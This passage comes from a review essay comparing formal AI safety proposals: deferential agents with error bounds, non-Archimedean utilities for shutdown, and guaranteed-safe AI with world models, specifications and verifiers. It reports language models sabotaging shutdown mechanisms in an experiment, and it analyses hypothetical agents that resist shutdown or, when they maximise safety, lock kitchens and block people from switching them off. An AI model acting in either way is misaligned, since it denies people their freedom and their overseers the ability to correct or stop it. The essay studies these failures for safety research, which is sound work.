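In practice, a designer would have to train a model to estimate most of these scores. Nayebi proves that small errors do limited damage. Let ε be the amount by which the agent's plan falls short of the best one, plus four times the largest error in its learned utility. Then

Pr(failure) ≤ ε(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃),

where failure means acting without approval, lying or having an avoidable impact. The Δs measure how far the weights exceed the three conditions. For the weights above they are 10, 210 and 1, so an ε of 0.01 limits the probability of failure to about 1.1%. Halving the error halves the limit.

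That standard is demanding, since an ε of 0.01 allows an error of at most 0.0025 in a utility where deference alone contributes 340. Larger gaps between the weights help up to a point, but a larger weight also magnifies any error in the score it multiplies. The paper's summary refers to mean squared error, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error in any situation. Training usually controls the average error, which can be tiny even if the model is badly wrong in a few rare cases.

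The guarantee becomes much weaker over several steps. Because the agent might give up deference now for rewards later, the theorem requires a discount factor γ below 1/3, or lower still if small impacts are possible. Even with γ = 1/3, a reward ten steps away counts for less than a fifty-thousandth of its value. Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards when γ is higher. The limit on failure also includes the factor 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term for each step, which is about 73,000 for γ = 0.3 and ten steps. The limit still grows in proportion to the error, but after a few steps only an extremely accurate model would keep it below 1.

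Any agents that the first one creates inherit its five objectives. But an attacker could overwrite the objectives, and Nayebi proves that no program can decide for every altered agent whether it will ever misbehave, though checking a fixed number of steps is feasible. Nayebi thinks the remaining work is ordinary machine learning. He says existing measures of truthfulness and impact work for chats of about 4,000 tokens but not yet for agents that run for hours.

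### Deferring because of doubt

Nayebi's agent waits because waiting earns a reward. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) starts with a robot whose only goal is to satisfy a person's preferences, which it has to learn. The robot can act, do nothing or ask the person to decide.

If the person sometimes makes mistakes, the robot asks only when it is uncertain. Suppose it is sure that an action is worth 10 and that doing nothing is worth 0. Asking a person who chooses wrongly 5% of the time is worth 9.5, so the robot acts without asking. If it instead thinks the action has a 70% chance of being worth 10 and a 30% chance of being worth −10, acting is worth 4 on average and asking is worth 6.5, so it asks. In 1,000 simulations by Benavoli and colleagues, a robot that kept only its best estimate of the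 person's preferences never asked. They conclude that a safe AI must represent its uncertainty.

They also argue that it must allow for incomplete preferences, which leave some options unranked. A robot's owner may care about both fast deliveries and undamaged flowerbeds without a fixed rate of exchange between them. If the robot makes her choose, she may choose differently on different days. A robot that assumes she has a single utility will conclude that she is prone to mistakes, so it will have less reason to ask her. Developers who train language models on human preferences usually create the same problem, because their raters must say which of two answers is better. Benavoli and colleagues would let people answer that they can't compare the options. The robot would then learn several utilities, and would probably be uncertain more often and ask more questions.

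### Why a fixed bonus for obedience is not enough

For the third part of their argument, on shutdown, they cite an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. Most of the models became more likely to resist when the experimenters put the instruction to allow shutdown in the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence over the user's messages.

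One remedy is to add a bonus to the robot's utility for obeying a shutdown command. Suppose the bonus is 50 and each unfinished task is worth 10. The robot obeys if it has four tasks left, but with six left it gains more by carrying on. No fixed bonus is large enough for every number of tasks. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because every obedient option would then have infinite value and the robot couldn't rank them.

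Benavoli and colleagues therefore use two numbers, ranking obedience above the value of the tasks. This utility is non-Archimedean, meaning that no finite amount of task value can make up for any loss of obedience. When there is only one step, Nayebi avoids the problem by capping the task reward at B. Over many steps the rewards add up, which is also why that theorem needs such heavy discounting.

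The obedience score has to depend on the command. Otherwise, the robot would either always prefer to be off and switch itself off, or always prefer to be on and resist shutdown. It might not learn this dependence from training data, for example if the data record people's choices but not whether they had asked for a shutdown. Benavoli and colleagues suggest building in the top level and learning only the task values.

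The same approach can fail for other top-level rules. If "do not kill" outranks everything else, a robot told to drive out for coffee may have to refuse, because every drive carries some risk of killing somebody. Benavoli and colleagues reply that shutdown is an easier case, since the command is clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences. For example, an aircraft's autopilot can safely switch off if a pilot is there to take over. They consider strict priority much harder for vaguer rules, but still possible if there is a similar safe state to return to. The robot could park the car, but it would then fail to fetch the coffee. They leave how to implement such a utility to future work.

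### A proved limit on the probability of harm

*Guaranteed safe AI* is a family of proposals that constrain harm instead of minimising it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe three parts:

1. a world model, which predicts what the AI's actions would do;
2. a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
3. a verifier, which produces a proof or another quantitative guarantee that the AI satisfies the specification in that model.

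The strongest guarantee is a proof that harm can't occur in the model. Often the aim is to keep Pr(harm) at or below a limit δ. This is the constrained formulation, in which anything that meets the limit is acceptable. The verifier doesn't need to know how developers built the AI or what it is trying to achieve.

Dalrymple and colleagues also require that the AI be able, at least in theory, to satisfy the specification completely, to relieve "optimisation pressure". This requirement alone would not stop Arbital's broomstick, whose goal can also be completely satisfied. The pressure ends only if the specification can be met with a probability below 1.

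*Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) proposes a system that first removes any action that breaks a constraint relevant to the situation, such as one on privacy, consent or deception, and only then considers helpfulness and style. An irreversible action should not become acceptable just because it would probably complete the user's task. Unlike a limit on probability, this filter either passes or rejects each action, so somebody has to decide how much risk counts as breaking a constraint.

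### Safety at any price

A safety-first ranking can recreate the problem it was meant to solve. Freire and Delgado's theorem doesn't depend on what the first objective is. If safety replaces success as the first objective, the agent will give up any amount of usefulness for a slightly lower probability of harm. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate their ranking with an agent that refuses a large reward because the route to it is less safe. The agent would refuse even if the difference in safety were only one in a billion.

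Often the agent would do nothing, which wastes its abilities but causes no damage. The danger is greater when doing nothing is not the safest option. People can hurt themselves at home even if an AI does nothing, so an AI that puts first the probability that nobody in a house gets hurt has a reason to lock the kitchen, guard the stairs and stop anyone from switching it off. Making harm as unlikely as possible is therefore a very different goal from causing no harm, although both put safety first.

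Nayebi's design largely avoids this problem. Its top objective concerns only the agent's own move, and waiting earns the full score with certainty, so further effort can't raise it. However, the agent sacrifices people's time. If it follows the design exactly, it asks permission for every action, however trivial, and none of the five objectives includes the time people spend answering. Benavoli and colleagues' shutdown rule is similarly easy to satisfy, but the coffee example shows that they offer no comparable solution for rules about uncertain harm.

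The guaranteed-safe approach addresses the problem most directly, because an agent gains nothing from reducing the probability of harm below the limit. However, the limit has to be above zero. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a household robot whose specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans". Read literally, this requirement would keep the robot from moving near anybody, unless its world model wrongly ruled out accidents. Shakerinava and colleagues suggest using a ranking more narrowly, to keep an AI inside a restricted computing environment.

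### Setting the limit and failing to meet it

Dalrymple and colleagues say that the limits should reflect society's view of acceptable risk, ideally reached through collective deliberation. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* describes a British programme that funds research on how to do this, including how affected groups could discuss acceptable risks and how bargaining methods could combine their views when they disagree. These are still research questions, so the programme doesn't yet supply a numerical limit. The proposals by Nayebi and by Benavoli and colleagues don't need a limit on the probability of harm, but someone still has to rank the objectives. In Nayebi's proposal, the designer also chooses the weights, the value of B and the auxiliary measures. Neither paper proposes a public process for such choices.

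A strict limit may be impossible to meet. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a cautious world model that, where people are hard to predict, includes everything they might do. The proof then has to cover every case. If those cases include a pedestrian stepping in front of a car at any moment, perhaps no moving car can be proved to meet the limit.

For self-driving cars, the proposal combines a ranked set of rules with a backup system that has a shorter list of safety requirements. Monitors check whether the assumptions of the world model still hold, and the backup takes over if they don't. This is sensible if the backup can bring the car to a safe stop. The proposal doesn't specify what should happen if even the shorter list is impossible to satisfy.

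Ammann also mentions limiting the probability of harm relative to what it would be if the system did nothing. Doing nothing always meets this limit because it adds no harm, and an AI under the limit has no reason to guard the stairs. But, like Krakovna and colleagues' baseline, the limit fails when doing nothing is itself dangerous, because almost anything then looks acceptable by comparison.

In Nayebi's game, the agent always has an acceptable move because it can always wait, and a person always answers. The rules don't specify what happens if nobody answers. The action filter in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* can remove every action, in which case a designer would need to supply a safe default.

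A limit also has no effect on developers who ignore it. The British programme originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". By May 2026, Ammann thought timely international agreement was less likely and had moved the programme's focus to making society more resilient, for instance with secure software. ARIA, the public agency that funds the programme, cancelled the part meant to develop a general-purpose workflow for such systems.

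### When the world model is wrong

A proof about a world model applies to the real world only as far as the model is accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy certain to be safe in the model is safe in the real world for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.0001, this bound is about 0.90 after 1,000 steps and 0.37 after 10,000. A verifier can include this uncertainty in its limit, but then long tasks need an extremely accurate model.

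*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) studies how to set cautious limits when nobody knows which theory of the world is true. Suppose the chance of harm is 0.001 under a theory with probability 0.9, and 0.2 under another with probability 0.1. The average is about 0.02, but a limit that holds under either theory must be at least 0.2. Using 0.2 protects people if the less likely theory is true, but it also rules out many actions that are probably harmless, and it can't account for a theory that nobody has considered.

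A model that usually predicts well can still be wrong where a mistake is dangerous, such as on a street with a school. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) reviews 163 works and concludes that predictive accuracy alone can't establish safety, because errors in observation, memory or feedback can lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the system updates itself.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on some beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that if an AI could reliably carry out dangerous plans, this would show that accurate models are possible. The first reply is convincing, but the second is weaker than it seems, because an agent needs to predict only what matters for its own plan, while a verifier has to consider everything the plan might damage.

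The specification can be wrong too. Harm is hard to define, and an easily measured substitute that works in ordinary situations may fail once a capable agent optimises for it. Dalrymple and colleagues consider learning the definition from data, but warn that even unlimited data may fit several different definitions. They hope AI systems will help find cases where two proposed specifications give different results. Ammann expects that, as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust will increasingly depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check.

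Strict rankings are especially vulnerable to errors because a tiny mistake in the first objective can override everything below it. Benavoli and colleagues reduce this risk for shutdown by building in the top objective and assuming that people make mistakes only about the tasks. All obedient options then tie exactly on it, so the robot can choose the most useful one. A learned estimate of harm would rarely produce such ties.

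Narrower specifications leave less room for error. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with machines that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. Engineers can state these requirements without defining harm in general, though the synthesiser requirement still depends on someone having listed the right pathogens.
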